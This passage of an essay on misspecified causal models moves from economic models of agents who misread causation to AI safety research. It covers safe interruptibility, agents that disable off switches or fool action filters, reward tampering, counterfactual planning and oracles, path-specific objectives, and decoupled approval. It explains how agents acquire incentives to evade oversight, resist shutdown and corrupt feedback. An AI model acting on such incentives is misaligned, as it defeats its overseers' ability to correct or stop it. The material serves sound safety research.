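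People who are right on average can still buy a useless supplement. In the 2016 version, Spiegler has a monopolist sell it to consumers whose causal model has the arrow reversed. If a unit costs 0.3 to make, the firm maximizes its profit by selling only about 29 per cent of the time, at a price of about 0.39. It limits sales because wide use would reduce the supplement's apparent benefit.

To avoid this loss, consumers would need forecasts that are correct for each choice separately. A perfect graph gives them that if it also contains a direct arrow between the choice and the outcome. An agent who added an arrow from supplement to health would compare the health of people who take the supplement with that of people who don't, and would find no difference. The new arrow is false, and the reversed one is still there, but the perceived gain falls to zero. (The comparison measures the supplement's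 true effect because people in the example don't choose it on the basis of their health.)

### Contracts with an agent who has the wrong model

*Equilibrium contracts and boundedly rational expectations* (Schumacher and Thysen, 2022) studies a firm that offers a contract to an employee who understands the business less well than the firm does. She fits a wrong causal graph to accurate data. The contract sets her pay for each level of output. She accepts it if she expects to do at least as well as she would elsewhere, and then chooses how hard to work.

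If the employee's graph is perfect, she accepts the same contracts as she would if she understood the business, provided she would behave the same way after accepting. Her expectations about output are correct on average, so the firm cannot get her to accept a job that leaves her worse off than her alternative. In models that simply assume the employee is overconfident, the firm usually can do this by promising high pay for good results that are less likely than she thinks.

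This result is consistent with the monopolist example, even though the customers there also had a perfect graph, because Schumacher and Thysen's employee knows what her alternative is worth. Spiegler's consumers use their wrong graph to estimate how healthy they would be without the supplement, and the monopolist profits from that estimate.

The wrong graph can still change how much the firm must pay for effort. In Schumacher and Thysen's main example, a marketer decides whether to make cold calls. The calls inform customers, which raises sales, but they also damage the firm's reputation, which lowers sales. Her graph leaves out reputation. Suppose that calls raise the chance of well-informed customers by 0.5, and that having informed customers raises the chance of high sales by 0.4. Calls also reduce the chance of a good reputation by 0.4, and a good reputation raises the chance of high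 sales by 0.2. The true effect of calling on the chance of high sales is

0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.12

If she always makes the calls, customer information and reputation are uncorrelated in her data, so she measures the effect of information correctly and thinks that calling adds 0.20 to the probability of high sales. If the effort of calling lowers her utility by 6 units, a marketer who understood the business would make the calls only if high sales were worth at least 50 units more to her than low sales (6/0.12). The marketer with the wrong model needs a difference of only 30 units (6/0.20). The firm can therefore motivate her with a smaller bonus, and may find it worthwhile to ask for calls that it would not otherwise pay for.

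If calls instead improved the firm's reputation by the same amount, the true effect would be 0.28 and she would still see 0.20. The firm would then need to pay her a larger bonus than it would pay a well-informed marketer. So an employer benefits when the employee overlooks a drawback of the work and loses when she overlooks an advantage. In some cases where she overlooks an advantage, the firm does best to have her alternate between working hard and slacking. This creates a correlation between information and reputation in her data, which makes her effort look more important to her.

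A causal graph can leave out some variables and still predict the effects of actions correctly. Schumacher and Thysen call an employee *behaviourally rational* if she correctly predicts the effect of each action on output, whatever her past actions and whatever the probabilities are. They show which variables her graph must include for this, often only some of those that matter to the business. Which ones she needs depends on how her job is organised. Even if effort has the same effect on output in two jobs, she can form different beliefs about that effect because it works through different intermediate variables. For example, a manager who doesn't understand the difficulties that his marketers face will overestimate their productivity, and therefore his own.

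The same logic applies to what a contract should reward. In the standard theory, pay should depend on an extra measure of performance only if it reveals something about the employee's effort that output does not. If the employee correctly predicts how output and the extra measure vary together, pay should depend on the measure only if she believes that it reveals something more about her effort. Schumacher and Thysen offer this as an explanation for why executives' pay often ignores how rival firms are doing.

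### Why the agent does not notice

A consumer in the dieter's dilemma could discover her mistake from existing records when the cost is 0.3. Her graph predicts that 60 per cent of people who take the supplement are healthy and 30 per cent of the rest, but the true figure for both groups is 50 per cent. Spiegler says this test would refute the model but assumes no one runs it. Schumacher and Thysen make the same assumption about the employee who alternates between effort and slacking, and explain that her graph gives her no reason to think the test is necessary.

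The results depend most on this assumption, and how reasonable it is depends on why the agent has the graph. One of Spiegler's explanations is that people can't keep track of every correlation, so they use a causal story to decide which ones to measure. In that case, someone could quickly correct the mistake by suggesting the right comparison. His other explanation is that the data for the comparison may not exist. One set of records might cover supplements and blood chemistry, and another blood chemistry and health, with nothing that links supplements to health directly. His 2014 draft shows that a simple method of filling in the missing values can lead to beliefs of exactly the form p_R, with a perfect graph. Even an agent willing to doubt its model would then have to collect new data to check it.

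Experiments help only if the agent measures the right variables. If consumers took the supplement at random and recorded only their blood chemistry, they would confirm their correct belief about the first arrow but learn nothing about the second. To test the second, they would also have to record their health.

When an agent always does the same thing, its records contain almost nothing to compare the results with. If the supplement costs less than 0.25 and everyone takes it, they expect to be healthy half the time, and they are. The marketer who always makes calls likewise predicts her sales correctly, and is wrong only about what would happen if she stopped. The form of her contract may not reveal the mistake either, because in some cases the same contract would be best for the firm if her beliefs were true. To discover their mistake, agents like these would have to try something that looks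 like a bad idea to them.

The assumption of unlimited data favours the agent. With enough records, someone whose graph has a single arrow from supplement to health will learn that the supplement does nothing, but a few records may show a benefit by chance. In another of his 2017 examples, Spiegler imagines consumers who judge racing tipsters by one remembered race. If there are no more tipsters than horses, tipsters with no skill can each predict a different winner and charge as much as a correct prediction is worth.

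The last assumption is that the graph never changes. Schumacher and Thysen suggest that an employee who became suspicious might look more closely at the business and discover the true graph, but they do not model how. They cite a study of large Indian textile factories, whose managers did not believe that basic practices such as inventory control would raise productivity. The managers changed their minds only after consultants had helped them extensively and the practices had proved effective in their own factories.

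## Learning algorithms that ignore part of their environment

The agents in the last section had a wrong causal graph because they measured the wrong correlations, or lacked the data to measure the right ones. A reinforcement learning system can also have a wrong causal graph because its learning rule assumes a causal structure from the start. With enough training, such a rule produces behaviour that is optimal for the structure it assumes, even if all the training took place in an environment with a different structure. A developer who picks a learning rule therefore also picks part of the agent's implicit causal model, often without meaning to.

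### Interruptions that the agent should not learn from

This line of work began with Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), on how a human operator could repeatedly interrupt a learning agent without teaching it to avoid or seek interruptions. In their example, a warehouse robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, so it gets no reward. The operator only wants to keep the robot dry, but the robot learns that outdoor work brings less reward than its designers intended, which gives it more reason to stay inside.

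Part of the remedy is to make an interruption a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. If the agent's policy is π, it actually acts according to

INT(π)(a) = θ · I · π_INT(a) + (1 − θ · I) · π(a)

Here I is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on the situation and determines when an interruption is called for. π_INT is the policy the operator imposes, such as stepping back from a cliff. The agent's records then look as if it had decided to step back by itself. θ is an upper limit on the probability of interruption. It starts below 1, so that the agent can still explore, and rises towards 1 as training goes on.

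The learning rule must also disregard the operator's interruptions. An agent is *safely interruptible* if, however often it has been interrupted, it eventually learns to act as well as possible on the assumption that it will never be interrupted again. That assumption is usually false, so meeting the definition requires a misspecification by design, and an agent that predicts its interruptions correctly can fail to meet it. In one of Orseau and Armstrong's proofs, an agent can receive a reward of 0.9 at every step by staying where it is, or 1 at every step by moving to a second location where the operator may override it. Each step of delay halves the value of a reward, so staying is worth 1.8 and moving would be worth 2 without interruptions. If the operator interrupts at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so an agent that predicts this correctly stays where it is and is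 never interrupted.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa, another common algorithm, is not, but can be made so with a small change. They also construct an idealised agent, too demanding for any real computer, that learns to do well in every deterministic computable environment and is still safely interruptible. They present it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down because shutdown lowers its expected reward. It shows that a highly capable agent can be safely interruptible, but not that agents built differently will be.

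### What each learning rule assumes

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) work out which environment suits each of several learning rules. They start from the *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of choosing each action in each state. In this model, the agent always carries out the action it chooses.

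Their *modified-action Markov decision process* drops this assumption. It adds a function P_A(a | π, s), the probability that the agent executes action a in state s when its policy is π. The function can represent an operator's override or a filter that blocks dangerous actions. It can also represent a damaged motor or the errors introduced when engineers compress a policy to fit cheaper hardware. Because P_A may depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who examines a neural network's internal activity before letting it act.

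An agent that takes P_A into account can get around it in two ways. It can steer towards states where it faces less interference, for example by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call the motive for this an *adversarial state incentive*. It can also adjust its policy so that the modification does less harm at the present step, perhaps by making a network look harmless to whoever inspects it. They call the motive for this an *adversarial policy incentive*. Both require a response incentive on P_A, so an agent whose implicit model leaves out P_A has neither. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its bad actions.

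In an ordinary Markov decision process, the usual learning objectives all lead to optimal policies. They come apart once something modifies the agent's actions.

The most direct objective is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

π* = argmax_π E[Σ γᵗ Rₜ | π]

Evolution strategies pursue this objective by trying variations of a policy and moving towards those that score better. They use only the policy and its score, and assume nothing about how the policy produces the score. The best policy is therefore optimal for the true environment, modifications included, and the agent can have both adversarial incentives. Ignoring the structure of the problem makes learning much harder, so most reinforcement learning algorithms make use of that structure.

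Q-learning keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), each of which is the total reward to expect from executing a in state s and acting well from then on. After every step it adjusts the entry for the action just executed:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max_{a′} Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward received, s′ is the new state and α sets the size of the adjustment. The maximum in the middle assumes that the agent will carry out its best action at the next step. P_A does not appear in the rule, and Langlois and Everitt show that the resulting policy is optimal for the environment as it would be without any modifications. Like the dieter, the agent has accurate data. It learns correctly what follows each executed action, and goes wrong only in assuming that it will execute what it chooses.

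Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one particular next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The action a′ is ambiguous only when something modifies the agent's actions. *Virtual Sarsa* draws a′ from the agent's policy, whether or not the agent executes it. Orseau and Armstrong made the same change to Sarsa, and it yields a policy for the unmodified environment, as Q-learning does. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent actually executed, so its estimates include the effects of future modifications.

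Empirical Sarsa still ignores modifications at the current step, because it chooses by comparing the values of executed actions. Suppose an agent can reach for a prize worth 1, but a supervisor blocks the attempt half the time and leaves it with nothing. It could instead take a guaranteed 0.6. Empirical Sarsa reaches for the prize because a successful reach is worth 1, even though an attempt is worth only 0.5 on average. One step earlier, it would correctly value this situation at 0.5 and might go elsewhere. It can therefore have an adversarial state incentive, but not an adversarial policy incentive.

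These claims describe the policies that satisfy each objective, which a learning process might never reach. Langlois and Everitt prove that, for agents that store their estimates in a table, Q-learning converges with probability 1 to the correct values for the unmodified environment, provided that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and the agent executes every action in every state infinitely often. Virtual Sarsa converges to the same values if its exploration also decreases to zero. More training therefore brings these agents closer to the optimal policy for the wrong environment.

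The theorem requires that every action be executed. If a filter always blocks an action, the agent never sees what that action does, and the theorem no longer applies.

Empirical Sarsa converges under similar conditions, provided some policy is best by the value estimates that result from following it. A counterexample with three actions has no such policy. As long as the agent sometimes chooses a different action, the third action looks best, with a value of at least 2.8 compared with 2 for the first. If the agent always chooses the third action, the environment substitutes the harmful second one, and the third action's value drops to −0.8.

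### Whisky and off switches

A small example shows the difference between the rules. An agent can drink some whisky for an immediate reward of 0.2 or walk past it. Either way, it then tries to pick up a gold coin worth 1, with no discounting. A sober agent always succeeds, but a drunk one stumbles and misses the coin half the time.

All the learners correctly find that picking up the coin is worth 1 when the agent executes that action and that stumbling is worth 0. Q-learning assumes that the better of these will happen, and Virtual Sarsa assumes that the agent will do what its policy chooses, which is to pick up the coin. Both value drinking at

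0.2 + 1 = 1.2

and walking past at 1, so they drink. Empirical Sarsa averages over what the drunk agent actually does:

0.2 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.7

It walks past, and so does an evolution strategy, which sees only that drinkers end up with 0.7 on average and abstainers with 1.

The example simplifies one of the small grid-based tests in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the original, the gold is worth 50 and the whisky 5, and a drunk agent acts at random most of the time. In another test, an agent has to walk through a corridor to reach a goal worth 50, losing 1 point per step. It faces a 50 per cent chance of an interruption that holds it in place until the episode ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by taking a longer route over a button that disables the off switch. An interrupted episode scores −100, so an agent that doesn't use the button averages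 less than −25. Using the button earns far more reward, but the designers want the agent not to use it.

Langlois and Everitt ran four algorithms on versions of both tests. They shrank the whisky world to a grid of four cells by two and biased the drunk agent's random moves away from the goal, since a few random steps do little harm on such a small grid. The results matched the theory:

| Algorithm | Environment for which its policy is optimal | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
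|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | without modifications | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | without modifications | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | with later modifications only | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | the true one | yes | no |

The answers show which way the trained agent was more likely to turn at its first opportunity. The main text of the paper reports 100 million training steps and 15 runs per algorithm, but an appendix reports 10 million steps and 10 runs, with all 10 final policies agreeing for each algorithm. The results for Virtual Sarsa on the off switch are less consistent than the table suggests. Its average probability of disabling the switch rose at the end of training, and individual runs moved back and forth between the two strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed step size they used in that test. In a third experiment, where a supervisor tests the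 agent in simulation, some learners again ignored oversight while others adapted to it.

Leike and colleagues had explained the contrast by the division between *off-policy* algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn the best policy while following a different one, and *on-policy* algorithms such as Sarsa, which learn the value of the policy they are following, including the effects of its faults. But the results depend on which next action the algorithm uses in its update. The division doesn't predict them, because Virtual Sarsa is on-policy and still drinks the whisky.

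The number of steps an algorithm uses for each update is a seemingly minor setting, but it can have the same effect. Leike and colleagues also trained Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning that uses neural networks. Such algorithms can update their estimates after one step or first add up the rewards from several. With three steps, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky, presumably because the longer sums reflected some of the drunk agent's stumbling. Leike and colleagues therefore set the number to one to study the purely off-policy case. Developers normally choose this number to speed up learning, and few would think of it as a choice about the agent's causal assumptions.

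### Wanted and unwanted blindness

The off switch and the whisky have the same causal structure. In both cases, something changes the agent's chosen action before the agent executes it, which lowers its reward. If an off switch stops the agent half the time before it can collect a reward of 1, and disabling the switch reduces that reward by 0.1, a learner that ignores interruptions expects 1 with the switch on and 0.9 with it disabled, so it leaves the switch alone. A learner that foresees interruptions expects only 0.5 with the switch on, so it disables the switch. The designers want the agent to ignore the off switch but take the whisky's effects into account, and P_A does not indicate which modifications the agent should ignore.

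Designers can control whether Q-learning takes changes to the agent's actions into account by choosing which actions to record. Suppose the drunk agent's log contains the action it chose rather than the one it executed. The log then shows that trying to pick up the coin while drunk works only half the time, so Q-learning assigns the attempt a value of 0.5 and drinking a value of 0.7. Q-learning now accounts for the stumbling because the log treats it as part of how the environment responds to the agent's actions. Langlois and Everitt conclude that one algorithm can pass both tests if the designer records executed actions for interruptions and chosen actions for damage.

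This works only when the modification depends solely on the agent's choice in the current state, so it can't represent a supervisor who inspects the whole policy. It also requires the designer to know in advance which kinds of interference the agent should learn from, and to have a system that logs them differently. If a robot recorded only the commands sent to its motors, it would treat an operator's override as a fact about the world, and Q-learning would teach it to avoid overrides.

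For the same reason, Q-learning does not always guarantee safe interruptibility. Leike and colleagues explain that the guarantee applies when the operator overrides the agent's action. If the operator instead holds the agent in place whatever action it takes, the interruption is part of the environment, and the agent can learn to prevent it.

Blind agents can also disable the off switch by accident. In the experiment, they left the button alone because it was out of their way. If it had been on the shortest route to the goal, they would have stepped on it.

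### Policy gradients and language models

When developers train language models by reinforcement learning, they usually use *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. Leike and colleagues say that neither these methods nor Sarsa is safely interruptible without modification. Orseau and Armstrong had left open whether policy-search methods could easily be made safely interruptible.

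The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, increases an action's probability more when more reward follows it. In the whisky example, drinking brings a total reward of 1.2 half the time and 0.2 otherwise, while walking past always brings 1, so the updates will on average favour walking past. REINFORCE should also learn to disable the off switch, because episodes in which it does so end with more reward. In decisions made before the interference begins, REINFORCE should behave like Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies.

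At the step where the environment interferes, REINFORCE may behave unlike both the algorithms that ignore the interference and those that adapt to it. Langlois and Everitt tested it on a single choice between three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, in an environment that mostly executed whichever actions the policy made unlikely. Over 100 runs, Q-learning and both kinds of Sarsa always chose the action with reward 1, and averaged −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to favour the action with reward −1, so that the environment would usually execute a better one, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the actions with rewards 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning and Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of its behaviour to later work.

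Training a language model normally adjusts the probabilities of text the model produced. If a supervisor blocks one of the model's commands, the command stays in the training log, and any reward lost through the block counts against the command. This suggests that policy-gradient training can teach language models to avoid interruptions when interruptions reduce their reward in training. However, this argument is based on the update rule, and confirming it would require training on an off-switch task.

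Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models, but their results leave this question open. They tested four models on the off-switch and whisky worlds without training them on either. All four did well in the whisky world. In the off-switch world, Qwen3-235B-Thinking averaged 41 on the hidden score, which counts only uninterrupted episodes, close to the estimated maximum of 40. This suggested that the model accepted interruption, but its reasoning showed that it had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect. When the tile stopped it, it concluded that it must have picked the object up.

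Çağatan and Zhao did train smaller models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the other gridworlds. They used a policy-gradient method that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In one of these worlds, a boat earns reward for crossing arrow tiles on a circuit. The models learned to shuttle back and forth over a single tile and never tried to complete a lap. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters ended with an observed reward of about 22, out of an estimated maximum of 50. Çağatan and Zhao explain that the models were competent enough to find a nearby reward at once, and then stopped exploring. The convergence theorems assume that an agent keeps trying every action, so a language model that stops exploring may fall well short of the optimum even when its objective fits its true environment.

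*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaire results from Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback stated a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown. This evidence is indirect, because the answers don't show whether the learning rule caused the stronger preference.

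## Leaving out a causal path on purpose, in the planning model or the objective

Q-learning ignores interruptions because of the form of its update rule. Designers can also make an agent disregard other effects of its actions, such as changes to its own goals or to a user's opinions. They can remove the effect from the agent's planning model, so that the agent plans as if the effect did not exist, or change the objective so that the agent gains nothing from the effect, even if it predicts the effect correctly.

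### Judging the future by today's goals

A reinforcement learning agent usually gets its reward from a computer program, the reward function. If the agent can alter this program, it may be able to raise its reward without doing its task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with a gridworld in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The reward at each step is

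R = θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

Each reward parameter θ is either 1 or −1, and the agent can flip it by standing on a certain tile. The designers want the agent to collect diamonds, but the initial parameters mistakenly reward rocks instead. A user stands on the agent's direct route and corrects both parameters if the agent comes by. An ordinary agent gets the most reward by setting both parameters to 1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

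Everitt and colleagues analyse a remedy called *current-reward-function optimisation*, which they trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on programs that can rewrite themselves. At time k, the agent chooses its action to maximise

Σ R(S_t; θ_k) rather than Σ R(S_t; θ_t)

where S_t is the state at a later time t and θ_t stands for the settings in force at that time. The agent scores every future state by the settings it has today, so flipping θ_rock no longer makes a future with rocks in it look any better.

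The agent's later choices will still follow whatever settings it has then, and its planning model can include this fact or leave it out. Everitt and colleagues call an agent that foresees the change *TI-considering* and one that ignores it *TI-ignoring*, where TI stands for time inconsistency. (Older papers call them "corruption aware" or "realistic", and "corruption unaware".)

An agent that foresees the change has an incentive to prevent it. Today it gets reward for gathering rocks, and a visit to the user would turn it into an agent that takes rocks out of the goal area. So it walks around the user, stays off the tiles and gathers rocks. This is an instance of Steve Omohundro's argument that agents will protect their goals so that their future actions keep serving those goals. In the causal influence diagram, a path runs from today's action through tomorrow's settings to tomorrow's action,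 and then to states that the agent scores using today's settings.

An agent that ignores changes to its settings plans as if it would always choose actions using its current settings. Its planning model has no causal arrow from the settings to its later actions, so the agent has no incentive to alter or preserve the settings.

| Agent | What it does about its reward settings | What it gathers |
|---|---|---|
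| Ordinary | sets both to 1 | rocks and diamonds |
| Current reward function, foresees the change | avoids the user and the tiles | rocks |
| Current reward function, ignores the change | passes the user, who corrects them | diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues derived these results for optimal agents, and the result in the last row depends on the layout. The agent has no reason to avoid or visit the user, so if the user stood in a far corner, it would gather rocks indefinitely. As an alternative, they discuss having the agent optimise the reward function it would have had if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. If that policy is to go to the user and stay there, the agent can work out that it would have ended up with the correct settings, so it gathers diamonds. However, it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

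Certain assumptions must hold for the agent that ignores the change to have no incentive to influence its reward function. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If people can inspect it, for example, the agent might change it to look more cooperative.

Such an agent will also give up its goals for very little. Suppose an agent that gets reward for diamonds expects to gather ten, and a stranger offers it one more for stepping on the tile that reverses θ_diamond. The agent assumes that it will go on gathering diamonds afterwards, so it expects eleven and accepts. But after the reversal diamonds count against it, so it gathers no more and has a reason to get rid of the one it was given. The agent accepts whether the stranger offers the diamond for the step or for the new setting itself. In the first case, the change of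 goals is a side effect. In the second, the reward function is no longer private, so the agent has an incentive to change it.

One reply is that an agent people can correct must have this weakness. An agent that turned down the stranger because it foresaw the result would avoid the user for the same reason. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether it is more important to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. A designer who wants to let the user change it must keep strangers away from the tiles by other means. That seems workable for a robot in a locked warehouse, but much less so for an agent that deals with the public.

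### Editing the model before planning

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) turns this idea into a general method for designing hypothetical systems with human-level general intelligence. The agent learns to predict its real environment as accurately as it can. It then uses these predictions to build a *planning world* that differs from reality in a way the designers chose. It works out the best action in the planning world and performs that action in the real one.

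In Holtman's design for a stop button, the agent has a mode, which is either "go" or "stop":

- in go mode, it performs the action that is best in the planning world
- in stop mode, it does nothing
- pressing the button switches it from go to stop for good

The planning world has no modes. People in it can press the button, but the agent carries on as before. If the agent correctly predicts that someone is about to press the button, it doesn't try to prevent this, because the press doesn't lower the utility in its plan. When someone presses the button in the real world, the agent stops. Holtman adds two automatic triggers that work the same way. One stops the agent after a fixed time, and the other stops it if the utility it expects in the planning world rises above a ceiling, which he treats as a sign that the agent has become too powerful.

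Holtman argues that greater intelligence would not lead the agent to see the button as an obstacle to its goals and remove it. Only the planner maximises the reward function, and in the planner's model of the world, the button does nothing. A more intelligent planner would make better plans for that modelled world. Expecting it to remove the button confuses the planner with the whole system. The argument holds as long as the edit to the model stays in place while the system learns, but the design does not guarantee this.

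The planner can still have indirect reasons to interfere with the button. Holtman imagines an agent that gets reward for making paperclips and considers threatening people until they help. The people in its planning world behave like real people, so threats work better on those who can't reach the button. The agent may therefore block access to the button, even though pressing it has no effect in its plans. Overseers would have to notice the attempt and press the button before the agent blocks access. If the planner predicts that they will always manage to do so, it has no reason to try.

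Other dangers come from effects that the edit does not cover. In a related design, people can replace the agent's reward function through an input terminal, and the agent plans as if today's reward function will stay in force. It therefore has no incentive to influence the terminal's signal, but it might still take the terminal apart to make paperclips from the metal. Holtman suggested keeping the terminal far from the agent's factory and supplying cheaper scrap metal near the factory. A harder problem, which Holtman considered unsolved, is that the agent might build a helper agent. It would have no reason to give the helper a stop button, so the helper could keep running after the first agent had stopped.

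The people in an edited model may also react to the effects of the edit. In his earlier simulations of the terminal design, people in the planning world attacked the agent because their terminal did not work. A real agent might then guard against an attack that real people, whose terminal does work, have no reason to make.

### Oracles that answer as if nobody will read the answer

A system that only answers questions, known as an *oracle*, can bring about what it predicts, as when a forecast of bankruptcy scares off investors. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle* to prevent this. On a small, random share of occasions, the system hides the oracle's answer from everyone, waits for the outcome and scores the answer automatically. On all other occasions, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone reads what it wrote. Its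 reward is

R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the system hides the answer and 0 if not, F is the quantity in question and o is the oracle's answer. S is a scoring rule that gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate, such as −(F − o)². Because only hidden answers count, the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads it. An answer that manipulates its readers earns nothing.

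Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24 and so on down to 0. If the prediction became public, each company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the network's prediction. The network's error fell to zero on hidden predictions but not on public ones, because a company that would have earned 6 without publicity earned 7.8 when the network publicly predicted 6. A network rewarded for accurate public predictions could have announced 10.5 for the same company and made it come true, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

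This oracle's model of the world can be entirely accurate. It can correctly predict that people will probably read its answer, but its objective excludes the occasions when they do. Holtman gets the same behaviour by changing the planning model instead, so that the people in it always see a blank screen, although real people always see the answer.

With perfect predictions the two oracles would give the same answers, but they learn from different evidence. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle learns from real cases in which nobody read its answer, so its users must occasionally go without one. Holtman's oracle must predict how people would act after seeing a blank screen, a situation that never appears in its records. He suggests that it could learn from occasions when people received the answer to an unrelated question. Both designs have a problem if people turn to a second oracle whenever they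 get no answer from the first, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

### Rewarding only some of the effects

A similar change to a recommender's objective can make it disregard its influence on users. *Agent Incentives* proposes building a model of the user's preferences, freezing it, and rewarding the recommender for the clicks that the frozen model predicts. The recommender then gets no reward for clicks that a polarising post produces by changing the user's opinions.

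Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise this to any part of the environment that they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. People's political beliefs are an example. The designers choose a default action ā, such as showing a random post, and the agent evaluates an action a by

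U(a, Z_ā) − U(ā, Z_ā)

where Z is the delicate part of the environment and Z_ā is the value it would have had under the default action. U(a, Z_ā) is therefore the utility if the agent did a but the delicate part developed as if it had done ā. The difference includes every effect of the action except those that pass through Z. The subtracted term is the same for every a, so in practice the agent maximises U(a, Z_ā).

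In a small test, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can knock the person into a river to get past. An ordinary agent does so and collects 10. An agent with a path-specific objective treats the person's position as delicate. It evaluates the short way as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, this agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues showed this by giving it a 10 per cent chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes knocked the person in by accident, then used the open path, and averaged 1.43. Under a corrected score that also deducted 11 for knocking the person in, the ordinary agent got −1 and the error-prone agent 0.9.

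Calculating Z_ā is the difficult part. For effects that last more than one time step, no experiment can determine it without further assumptions, because that would require knowing how one person would have developed under two different histories. Designers can run the default policy in a simulator, estimate how the delicate part usually changes, or hold that part at its present value. Any of these estimates removes the control incentive, even if it is inaccurate, as long as it does not depend on the agent's action.

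None of these methods removes side effects, so a recommender with no incentive to radicalise a user may still do so by showing him articles he already likes. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only if the delicate part is *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do much harm. They point out that earlier proposals, including the frozen model of preferences, relied on the same assumption without acknowledging it. They think stability is plausible for political preferences, which already withstand competing pressures, but they see no general way to prove it.

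An obvious reply is to penalise the influence as well. In a post in the series about Mr Jones's lawn, Ward, Everitt and colleagues distinguish between an agent that tries not to influence users, which a penalty on influence produces, and one that doesn't try to influence them, which a path-specific objective produces. The path-specific objective does nothing about echo chambers. Adding a penalty might help with these, but it would also bring back the incentive to keep users' preferences from changing.

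### Separating the action from the feedback

An agent that learns from a supervisor's ratings may find a way to corrupt them. Suppose it can work, which the supervisor rates 1, or press a button, which the supervisor rates 0 but which adds 10 to the rating the agent receives. An ordinary agent receives 10 for pressing and 1 for working, so it learns to press.

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) have the agent choose two actions independently. It performs the first, asks the supervisor about the second, and learns only from the supervisor's answer. If the agent presses the button half the time, the extra 10 points are added to half of its ratings for working and half of its ratings for pressing. The average rating is then 1 + 5 = 6 for working and 0 + 5 = 5 for pressing, so working still leads by one point, as it would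 without the button.

The general argument concerns the policy-gradient update, which changes the policy's parameters w after each answer by

α (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s)

Here k is the action the agent asked about, δ(s, k) is the supervisor's true rating of it in state s, and c is the corruption. The gradient ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move w to make k more likely, and α sets the size of the change. The agent chose k independently of the action that produced c, and ∇ log π(k | s) averages to zero over actions drawn from the policy. The terms involving c therefore also average to zero, and the expected update is the same as with true ratings.

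The proof requires the corruption to add the same amount to the rating whatever the agent asks about. It would not hold for a button that raised only the ratings for pressing buttons, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic kinds of tampering violate this assumption. They also assume that the supervisor can foresee an action's long-term consequences well enough to rate it. In a three-dimensional simulated environment built for studying tampering, ordinary agents learned to tamper, while agents with decoupled approval avoided it and still performed the task well.

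### Rewarding one step at a time

Some undesired strategies need several steps, with an early step making a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to remove the incentive for these with *myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA for short. At step i, the two kinds of agent maximise

ordinary reinforcement learning: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + expected later rewards

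MONA: r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + approval(sᵢ, aᵢ)

The approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, so the agent can still learn long plans, but only from the overseer's foresight, not from what actually earned reward. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test for control incentives to prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its present action, for example by misleading the overseer.

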